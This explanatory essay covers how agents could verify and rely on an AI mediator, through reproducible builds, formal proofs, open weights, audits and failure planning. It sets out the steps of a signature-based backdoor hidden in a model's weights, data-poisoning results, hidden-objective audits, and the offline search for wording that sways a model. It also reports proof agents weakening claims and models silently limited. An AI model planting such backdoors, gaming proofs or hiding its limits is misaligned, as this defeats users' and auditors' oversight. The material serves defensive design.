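The compiler could also be malicious. In 1984, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor to one program and copies this behavior into every new compiler it builds, leaving no trace in any source code. The remedy is *bootstrapping*, building each tool from a simpler one, starting with a program small enough for a person to check by hand. In *Trusting your computing with Lance and Anton*, Bressers (2026) discusses bootstrapping with two founders of a verifiable-computing company and remarks that almost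 nobody thinks about these problems any more.

### Machine-checked proofs about code

A matching binary shows B which code is running, but B could still misread it. *Formal verification* proves that a program has a property for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone tried. It requires a model of how the computer behaves, a *specification* that defines the property exactly, and a proof that a small program called a proof checker can confirm. B might want proofs that the mediator never draws (Go, Go), that no firm can gain by lying, and that B's report affects what A hears only through A's recommendation.

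Until recently, such proofs were too expensive for most software. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that AI would change this because language models could write the proofs. Their mistakes wouldn't matter, since the checker rejects every invalid proof and makes the model try again.

Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The researchers took existing tests that feed random inputs to the libraries and restated each one as a claim that the compiled program would exit normally on every input. Claude wrote the proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs, limited to inputs under 64 MB and programs that do one thing at a time.

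By comparison, verifying the operating system kernel seL4, which has about 8,700 lines of code, took 20 person-years. The seL4 proof establishes much more, because it shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires, while Anthropic's proofs mainly rule out crashes and memory errors. But a mediator's decision code could be far shorter than seL4, so it is now reasonable to expect an operator to verify it.

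Anthropic's proofs and those in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) apply to compiled binaries, so nobody has to trust the compiler, and Thompson's trick of hiding a backdoor in it would fail. The closest example to a mediator is *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), which proves that the code library of the messaging app Signal keeps messages secret and authenticates the people exchanging them. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, but people have to trust only about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine rules.

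A proof can mislead if those trusted lines contain a false assumption. Suppose the loading-bay operator proves that no firm gains by lying, but the specification assumes that firms always obey. The theorem is true under the rule for rushed and calm trucks, but a rushed A can still gain by lying and then disobeying.

Such mistakes are more likely if an AI also writes the specifications. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, cite a study in which an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematical statements into a formal language. The checker accepted 89.5% of the translations, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Tolmach and Klaus also warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the claim it is proving.

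*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved. The software that a verified program runs on can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified compression program and finding a memory error in the unverified code that runs programs written in the language Lean.

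### Commitments that other programs can read

Agents that can read each other's code can sometimes do without a mediator. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. In a *program equilibrium*, neither player can gain by submitting a different program.

At the loading bay, both firms could submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, Wait. Otherwise, Go." Both trucks then wait, and each firm gets 6, as it would with an acting mediator. If A submits anything else, B's truck goes and A gets at most 2.

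Tennenholtz proved, as *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) summarises, that program equilibria can produce any *individually rational* outcome, meaning one that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself whatever the others did. At the loading bay that minimum is 2, so lopsided outcomes qualify too. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that every ordinary equilibrium in definite actions also remains possible, since players can submit programs that ignore each other. If A always goes and B always waits, letting them read each other's code need not change what they do.

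Requiring identical programs is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two programs with this requirement will fail to cooperate if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. At the loading bay, both trucks would drive in every morning and both firms would get 0.

There are two known ways to make such programs less fragile. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Two programs of this kind cooperate even if their code differs. The other way is to use a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. If both players use it with ε = 5%, each decision takes 20 program runs on average. With three players, each simulation leads to nearly two more, so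 the number of runs can grow exponentially.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that simulation works even against programs that are hard to interpret. This matters for language models because nobody can prove much about what a model will do, but anyone with its weights can run it.

### What published weights allow

Published weights let agents check a mediator in three ways. First, an agent can compute the weights' fingerprint and compare it with the one in the attestation to confirm that its copy is identical. Second, it can test that copy in private, as often as it likes. If the operator hosted the only copy, it might recognise an auditor's test cases and have the mediator behave well only on those. Third, researchers can study the model's internal calculations, for example to see whether it represents A's name differently from B's.

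These checks don't reveal the complete rule the model follows. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>400</sup> possible sequences of 100 words, so even a billion tests would cover almost none of them. Agents can use random tests to estimate how the model treats ordinary messages, but those tests are very unlikely to find a rare phrase that makes it favour one agent. The weights also don't show how the developer trained the model, or why.

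### Backdoors that no test can find

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that only certain inputs trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest trainer can plant one that no feasible test will detect. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company then sells applicants a tiny change that guarantees approval, perhaps to the last digits of the amount they request.

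Formally, the trainer produces a model *h̃*, which answers +1 or −1, and a secret backdoor key *bk*. Anyone with the key can turn any input *x* into a very similar input that reverses the answer:

$$\tilde h(\text{Activate}(x;\,bk)) = -\tilde h(x)$$

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish *h̃* from an honestly trained model. One construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the public key can check. At the loading bay, it would work like this:

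1. The trainer adds a hidden step to the model, which checks whether small details of a message form a valid signature on the rest of it.
2. If they do, the model gives whatever answer the key holder wants. Otherwise, it answers as it would have without the backdoor.
3. A pays the key holder to adjust the small details of its message. A page of ordinary text offers hundreds of choices between equivalent words, which is enough to hide a signature.

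Since nobody without the key can forge a signature, a tester who lacks it can't find even one message on which the backdoored and original models differ. Even someone who has seen several doctored messages can't make a new one. The backdoor also survives further training of the usual kind.

That proof assumes that the tester can only send queries. Goldwasser and colleagues have a second result for testers who can see the weights, but it covers only much simpler models:

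| | Tester can only send queries | Tester has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any | Two simple kinds, including random networks with one hidden layer |
| What the trainer tampers with | The finished model | The random numbers used in training |
| Main assumption | Nobody can forge the signatures | Certain problems about lattices or networks are too hard to solve |

The theorem therefore gives agents a strong reason to distrust a mediator with secret weights if they have no reason to trust its trainer. It leaves open whether a trainer could hide a backdoor equally well in a language model with published weights. Later work suggests this may be possible. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that writes a hidden trigger directly into a model's weights.

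Kaneko also proves a more reassuring result about attackers who can only poison the training data, by labelling some examples according to a secret trigger. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with the weights and the same number of labelled examples can learn to recognise it by running the same training. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, an easy trigger became recoverable as the attack began to work, while with a hard trigger both the attack and the recovery did no better than chance.

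But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and an auditor who has never seen the backdoor in use may have none. Kaneko's result also doesn't cover an operator that trains its own model and can change the weights or random numbers.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest proving that training followed an agreed procedure and used random numbers the trainer didn't choose. The loading-bay firms could supply those numbers the way they supply the seed for each morning's draw. But such proofs take far more computation than the training itself, and they don't help much if the operator also chooses the data and method.

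Publishing the training data doesn't let agents check everything either. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues had Claude write training data that passed safety screening but still made a small model misaligned. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (2026), Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean, contrasting data to poisoned data that has little effect alone can create a hidden backdoor in small models.

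### Audits for hidden objectives

A model might also favour A because of a goal it learned in training, with no secret trigger. Auditors are more likely to find such a goal than a trigger, because the goal may show up in many ordinary situations.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it predicted would get high scores from the systems that rate AI answers, and to hide this objective. They taught it, for example, to add chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

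*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI auditor on 56 models with planted behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, which the models did not reveal when asked. Tools that examined the models' internal calculations sometimes helped, but the auditor did best with tools that only sent the models varied prompts. Its success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour.

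Access to the weights can help, but it may matter less than access to the training data. In both studies, the researchers had planted something for auditors to find. If an audit of a real mediator finds nothing, that is weaker evidence, because no one knows how often auditors would miss a more carefully hidden goal.

### Searching for a winning report

Published weights also help agents that want to cheat, because they can practise on their own copy of the model with no limit on sessions. An agent could write thousands of versions of its message, run the mediator's model on each, and send only the one that gets it the most favourable result.

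For example, suppose A's true delay cost is 3, and rewording the message without changing its facts shifts the cost the model reads by about 0.5 either way. If these shifts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, A can expect the following:

| Wordings tried | Highest cost the model reads, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4 |

With the weights, A can also calculate which words to change to raise the number fastest, so it would probably do better than it would by rewording at random. If B writes one plain, honest message, B will lose to A whenever the model has to judge whose need is greater.

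It is hard to let agents predict a model's decisions without also letting them search for a message that gets the decision they want, because both involve running the model on messages they haven't sent. Keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent this search, because an operator that owns A can still do it, while B can't.

### How much to publish

| Arrangement | What agents can predict | Who can search offline | What agents must trust |
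|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Any case they run themselves | Everyone | That the model has no hidden trigger |
| Weights shown only to auditors | Only what the auditors report | The operator and the auditors | The operator and the auditors |
| Readable rule, with a model that only fills in forms | Every probability, once they know the forms | Everyone, but with little to gain | That the rule and forms cover what matters |

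The third arrangement is best wherever a form can hold the relevant facts. If each firm's form contains a delay cost from 0 to 10 and a latest departure time in quarter-hours, there are only 1,056 possible forms, so an ordinary computer can check the decision code on all 1.1 million pairs of forms. A form also holds only about 10 bits of information, while a digital signature needs hundreds, so nobody can hide a signature in a form to get it into the decision code.

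The model that fills in the forms could still have a backdoor, but with separate calls and a rule that rewards honesty, A would gain no more from using the backdoor than from a prompt injection.

Deciding whether to publish the weights is harder for disputes over quality, where the model has to judge. If only auditors see the weights, most parties can't use them to search for wording that sways the model. The auditors can also publish a fingerprint of the weights so that agents know the mediator is running the model the auditors examined. Shumailov and colleagues also suggest that an open model could vet a private one inside a sealed environment. But if the operator trained the model itself, the agents may prefer open weights from a company with no stake in their disputes. To make searching harder, the operator could approve several open models from different companies and use a public beacon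 to pick one after both parties have committed to their reports. A party would then have to find wording that sways all of them.

### When the version changes

Anything agents learn from code or weights applies only to the version they examined. An update can change a model's biases, as happened with DeepSeek-V3. Proofs about a binary no longer apply when the binary changes, although AI may now be able to repair them with little effort.

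Agents can protect themselves by keeping a list of approved fingerprints and refusing to send reports to any other version. The operator should announce each update early enough for agents to rebuild the code and repeat their tests. It should also record every version in a public log where it can add entries but never change them, so that it can't show A one version and B another. Ryan discusses such a log, which the Go programming language uses for its libraries.

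A long notice period is risky when the update fixes a security flaw, because attackers can use the flaw in the meantime. The operator could keep the decision rule and the model's weights in separate files from the code that handles encryption and messages. Agents could then agree to accept urgent fixes to the encryption and messaging code at short notice, while still requiring the full notice period for any change to the decision rule or weights. If even the short notice period is too long, the operator can suspend the service until agents have approved the fix.

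Anyone can keep running an old version of an open-weights model for as long as suitable hardware exists. If only the developer can run the mediator's model, the developer can end the commitment by retiring the model, even if the operator wants to keep it.

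## Planning for a mediator that fails or that everyone depends on

A mediator can pass every check described so far and still go offline, have its reports stolen or come under new ownership. The more agents rely on it, the more harm such a failure does. Banks, companies and governments have long relied on trusted third parties, some of which failed badly.

### Three trusted parties that failed

When a browser connects to a website, it checks a *certificate*, a signed statement that an encryption key belongs to that site. Browsers worldwide accepted certificates from DigiNotar, a Dutch company that also issued them for the Dutch government. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), an investigation for the security firm Fox-IT, traces how an intruder broke into DigiNotar in 2011. The intruder entered the company's outer web servers on 17 June, reached the servers that issued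 certificates on 1 July, and produced the first false certificate on 10 July.

DigiNotar noticed the breach on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and thought it had contained the problem. But it had missed one for google.com, which attackers used for weeks to impersonate Google to about 300,000 users, almost all in Iran. DigiNotar revoked that certificate only after someone posted it publicly on 28 August.

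The investigators found 531 false certificates but couldn't rule out others, because DigiNotar kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled. So nobody could safely rely on any certificate from those servers, even the genuine ones. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in secure hardware, but an intruder who controlled a server could use any key that staff had left active. SC Magazine lists more basic faults, such as weak passwords and unpatched software. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt that September. Chrome and Safari now require new certificates to appear in public logs, where a site's owner can spot a false one.

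The problem with LIBOR was the people who supplied the information. LIBOR was an interest rate that set the payments on contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each day, large banks reported what they would expect to pay to borrow from each other. For the dollar rate, the administrator discarded the four highest and four lowest of 16 reports and averaged the rest. But the banks also held contracts whose value depended on the result, and some of their traders asked colleagues to report a rate that suited them.

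Discarding extreme reports doesn't stop this. Suppose the honest reports run from 2.01% to 2.16% in steps of 0.01, so the middle eight average 2.085%. If the bank at 2.12% reports 2.00% instead, the administrator discards the false report, but the 2.04% report moves into the middle eight and the average falls to 2.075%. On a three-month contract covering $10 billion, that difference is worth $250,000.

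Traders at Barclays had been making such requests since at least 2005, and regulators announced the first fine, against Barclays, in 2012. Banks paid roughly $9 billion in penalties. Regulators moved markets to rates based on actual transactions, and the main dollar versions of LIBOR ended in 2023. A mediator that relies on unverified reports could likewise switch to records where they exist, for example by reading delivery logs instead of asking firms how late they were.

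Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, many of which trusted it because Switzerland was neutral. The CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly bought the company in 1970 and sold many customers machines whose codes they could break. Some customers grew suspicious, and Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992, but the full story came out only in 2020, when The Washington Post and two European broadcasters published it. By then the owners had broken up the company and sold it, and its customers could not take back the secrets they had revealed. Agents should therefore ask who ultimately owns a mediator's operator and suppliers, and ask again whenever one of them is sold.

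### Are trusted third parties security holes?

Szabo (2001) argued in *Trusted Third Parties are Security Holes* that assuming a trusted third party in a design creates a security hole. The assumption doesn't make the party trustworthy, so someone still has to plug the hole by other means.

Financial markets offer the best reply. Once two firms agree on a trade, a *clearing house* becomes the seller to the buyer and the buyer to the seller, so neither firm loses if the other goes bankrupt. It also cancels debts that offset each other. Suppose A owes B 10, B owes C 10, and C owes A 10. If B goes bankrupt, C may lose 10 while A still owes 10 to B's creditors. If all three debts run through a clearing house, they cancel, and nobody loses money when B goes bankrupt.

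This worked when the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. According to *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a London clearing house unwound 66,390 of Lehman's trades, with a face value of $9 trillion. It used about a third of the collateral that Lehman had provided, and no other member lost money. BIS's *CCP failures* (2018) counts only three failed clearing houses in the previous 50 years, plus several near-failures.

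But a clearing house replaces many small risks with one large one. *The Failure of a Clearinghouse* (Bignon and Vuillemey, 2017) examines one that failed in Paris in 1974, after sugar prices had risen sixfold in a year. The clearing house required the same deposit per ton of sugar from every broker, regardless of the size of the broker's position. One broker, Nataf, went from 9% of all open positions in January to 56% in December. Prices began to fall on 21 November, and four days later Nataf's account was overdrawn. The clearing house took another week to declare a default and kept registering Nataf's trades in the meantime.

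Bignon and Vuillemey argue that the clearing house was taking risks with other people's money. Its shareholders could lose at most 31.8 million francs. Selling Nataf's position promptly could have cost them much of that, but if prices recovered they would lose nothing. The clearing house therefore supported closing the market, hoping that an emergency rule would settle every trade at about 20% above the latest price. It also refused an offer for Nataf's position that would have cost it about a quarter of its market value. France's highest administrative court overturned the closure, and the market reopened under a new clearing house in January 1976. The old clearing house's large shareholders lost almost everything, and sellers gave up much of what they were owed.

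The operator of an AI mediator could face the same temptation if one client supplied half its business and got into trouble. The operator would have a reason to favour that client just when the other agents most needed the mediator to be neutral.

Nasdaq Clearing survived a similar problem in 2018. Einar Aas, a Norwegian trader, had bet that Nordic and German electricity prices would converge. On 10 September the gap between them widened 17 times more than average, according to FIA, a trade association. Aas couldn't cover his losses, and selling his position left €114 million that his collateral didn't cover. Nasdaq paid the first €7 million, and the other members paid €107 million from a shared fund of €166 million, which they refilled within a week.

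BIS points to two weaknesses in how Nasdaq set Aas's deposit. Nasdaq gave him a 50% discount on the assumption that the two prices would keep moving together, and it charged him nothing extra for holding a large part of a shrinking market. The members were also lucky with the timing. Reuters' *High stakes* (2018) reports that the shared fund grew from €74 million in March to €166 million on 1 September. With March's fund, the first two layers of protection would have fallen €33 million short, although Nasdaq had further reserves.

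Clearing supports Szabo's point that relying on a trusted third party creates a security hole that needs plugging. Clearing houses plug it with deposits, shared funds and rules for default. They get into trouble when the deposits and funds are too small, or when these safeguards don't account for how much depends on one member.

### When a hosted model disappears

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the government's security concern. The company believed the concern was a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards.

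Lawfare describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a British member of parliament who said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic restored access worldwide on 1 July.

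A mediator built on Fable 5 would have been offline for 12 weekdays because of a dispute that had nothing to do with its users. Tech Policy Press reports that Mythos 5 came back first for a list of approved organisations. If firm A had been on the list and firm B had not, A could have gone on using a mediator that B could not reach. Fable 5 came back with extra safeguards that sent some cybersecurity questions to a weaker model, so an operator would have needed to retest it before relying on it again.

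It could happen again with little warning. The Center for American Progress argues that the episode turned a voluntary arrangement for government access to new models into licensing in practice. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the government had still not published the framework in October, so it was unclear which models the framework covers.

A model's developer can also deliberately change the service. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a policy of limiting the model's usefulness for some AI research without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic reversed the policy after a backlash, and Willison quotes Anthropic's promise to make the limits visible. A mediator's operator should therefore have a contract that requires the developer to give notice of any change in how the model handles requests, and should run a fixed set of test cases every day to detect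 unannounced changes.

### One error in every dispute

Human arbitrators make mistakes, but different arbitrators tend to make different ones. If one model handles 100,000 disputes and misreads a common delivery clause that decides 1% of them, 1,000 parties will lose because of the same mistake. Asking the model to look again may well produce the same answer. Once sellers' agents notice the error, they can put that clause into every contract.

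A second and third mediator help only if they fail at different times and for different reasons. Suppose each of three mediators is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three are down together with probability

$$0.01^3 = 0.000001$$

which is about 32 seconds a year. Now suppose that some failures have a common cause, such as an outage at a cloud company that hosts all three. Let *c* be the probability of the common cause, and *q* the probability that a mediator fails on its own when the common cause is absent. Each mediator still fails 1% of the time, so *c* + (1 − *c*)*q* = 0.01. The probability that all three are down is

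$$c+(1-c)\,q^3$$

If a tenth of each mediator's failures come from the common cause, *c* is 0.001 and *q* is about 0.009. The second term is then less than one in a million, so almost all of the risk comes from the common cause.

| Share of each mediator's failures due to the common cause | Probability that all three are down | Time per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001% | 32 seconds |
| 1% | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
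| 10% | 0.1% | 8.8 hours |
| 50% | 0.5% | 44 hours |

With a 10% share, adding a fourth mediator would prevent only about 23 seconds of downtime a year. Moving one of the three to a different cloud company would prevent far more.

The same calculation applies to wrong decisions. If three models each decide 1% of cases wrongly and the majority wins, about 3 in 10,000 final decisions would be wrong if the models' errors were independent. If a tenth of each model's errors came from a shared cause that misled all three in the same way, about 12 would be wrong. An operator can estimate the overlap by giving the models test cases with known answers and counting how often a given pair is wrong on the same case. This would happen about once in 10,000 cases if their errors were independent, or about 11 times if a tenth were shared.

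Models from different companies can still fail for the same reason. They may have been trained on the same text or on each other's outputs, and their developers may be subject to the same government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. A mediator that used Anthropic's model as its main system and GPT-5.6 as its backup could have lost access to both.

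Failures can also spread from one system to another. *Clearing risks in OTC derivatives markets* (2018) warns that clearing houses and large banks can make each other's problems worse under stress, and recommends considering their risks together. If one mediator goes down and all its users switch to another, the extra load may take that one down too. The operator of a backup should reserve enough capacity for everyone who might switch to it.

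### What to do when the mediator is silent

Agents need to agree in advance on what to do if no recommendation arrives. The fallback must be an equilibrium without the mediator, which rules out having both firms wait. It should also not give anyone a reason to cause an outage. The table compares four possibilities with the 5.25 that each firm averages when the mediator works.

| Rule for a morning without the mediator | A's average | B's average | Who gains from an outage |
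|---|---|---|---|
| A goes first | 7 | 2 | A |
| A goes first on odd dates, B on even dates | 4.5 | 4.5 | Whichever firm has its turn that day |
| A public coin toss after the deadline decides | 4.5 | 4.5 | Neither |
| Each firm waits with probability 2/3 | 4.67 | 4.67 | Neither |

Turn-taking gives each firm a reason to attack the mediator on the days when that firm has its turn, even though the rule looks fair. A coin toss removes that reason if nobody can know the result before the deadline, and a public randomness beacon can supply the toss. The last rule has a slightly higher payoff, but neither firm can easily check that the other is randomising correctly.

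The firms also need a signal that both can see, because they may collide if A follows the mediator while B follows the fallback. The mediator could post a public notice each morning once both firms have confirmed receiving their recommendations. If no notice appears by the deadline, the coin toss applies. A firm could block the notice by refusing to confirm, but it would not gain, because even a firm told to Wait expects 4.67 under the mediator's rule, compared with 4.5 under the coin toss.

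An acting mediator needs a time limit on its authority, so that control returns to the agents if it stops responding. For a dispute over money in escrow, the simplest fallback is to extend every deadline by the length of the outage. If the money instead went to the buyer automatically, the buyer would benefit from keeping the mediator offline.

### Keeping little and spreading the rest

A central mediator collects secrets that would otherwise be spread across thousands of places. If 10,000 firms send it reports that are each worth $500 to a rival, a thief who breaks into it can steal $5 million worth of secrets. That is 20 times the $250,000 limit calculated earlier for secrets on a single machine.

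The operator should therefore delete each report as soon as the time for appeals and audits has passed, and keep only its commitment and the signed result. DigiNotar's experience also shows why another organisation should hold a copy of the operator's logs that the mediator can add to but not change or delete.

A model supplier's terms can prevent a mediator from keeping a promise to delete data. In June 2026, Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 to investigate attacks on the model's safeguards. A mediator that used the model under those terms could not truthfully promise its users that their reports would be deleted by evening. The operator can avoid this problem by running an open-weights model on a rented machine.

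Using several operators makes a total outage less likely but a leak more likely. If three operators hold every report and each has a 1% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance that at least one leaks that year is about 3%. It is better for one operator to receive each report while the others stay ready with the approved code and weights but no data. If the first goes down, the agents send their reports again. They should choose backups that differ in as many ways as possible, including the owner, model family, cloud company, chip maker and country.

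### Exit and appeal

An agent can't leave a bad mediator if the agent's records and contracts work only with that mediator. Each agent should keep signed copies of its own reports and recommendations in a format that other mediators can read, and its contracts should name a replacement mediator. Suppose B would lose 50 points by moving, which is 0.2 points a morning over a year of 250 mornings. The operator could then give B terms up to 0.2 points a morning worse than a rival's, and B still wouldn't gain within the year by leaving. Making it easier to move reduces the operator's power to set terms, even if nobody moves.

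Appeals should go to a different model family or to a person, not just to a new session with the same model. If an appeal shows that the model misread a common clause, the operator should search for every earlier case with that clause and offer to reopen it. Because this search requires the disputed contract terms, the operator has a reason to keep them longer than the rest of a report, if the parties consent.

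### Rehearsing failure

A fallback that nobody has tried may not work. Forrester's *Total Recall*, a consultancy's response to the June order, recommends testing backup models before they are needed and listing every process that depends on one particular model. A mediator's operator could run these drills:

1. Switch the mediator off on a random morning without warning, and check that both firms follow the fallback.
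2. Run a day's cases through the backup model, and compare its decisions with the main model's.
3. Have a second operator rebuild the service using only the published code, the approved weights and the agents' own records.
4. Pretend that a thief has copied every stored report, and time how long it takes to work out what was there and tell everyone affected.
5. Pretend that the largest client has stopped paying or started cheating, and check that the operator can suspend it.

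The first drill lowers each loading-bay firm's average payoff by 0.75, a loss small enough that the firms can hold the drill several times a year. The Paris clearing house would have failed the fifth drill.

### When outside supervision should start

Two firms sharing a loading bay can supervise their mediator themselves. If a whole industry depends on a mediator, no single user has much power over it, and its failure also harms people who never chose it.

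The threshold for supervision could be set at the point where a plausible failure would cost users more than the operator could pay. Suppose one point at the loading bay is worth $100. Each pair of firms loses 1.5 points, or $150, every morning of an outage. An outage of 12 mornings, as in June 2026, would cost each pair $1,800. An operator with $5 million in reserve could compensate about 2,800 pairs, so supervision should start before it serves that many.

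A second threshold should depend on concentration, because a small mediator may still be the only one in its market. For example, the agents could ask for supervision once a mediator handles a quarter of a market's dealings or one client supplies a quarter of the mediator's business. These figures are judgment calls, but they are easier to agree on before the operator becomes powerful.

A supervisor should be able to inspect the mediator's records, require larger reserves and order a handover to another operator. The Dutch government needed something like the power to order a handover at DigiNotar, where a director acting for the state took over operations on 3 September 2011, within a week of the public disclosure. In Paris, the clearing house and the other parties argued over a settlement for six months before an administrator took charge.

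Supervisors can fail too. The French minister closed the sugar market under pressure from the clearing house and brokers that stood to gain. In a later version of their study, Bignon and Vuillemey (2020) found that giving supervisors discretion over a failed institution's debts created new conflicts of interest. Giving a supervisor the power to shut down a mediator also adds another party that can take it away from its users, as the US government did with Fable 5. The law should therefore state in advance the grounds on which a supervisor may step in, require it to give reasons, let the operator and agents appeal, and keep the fallback available during an appeal.
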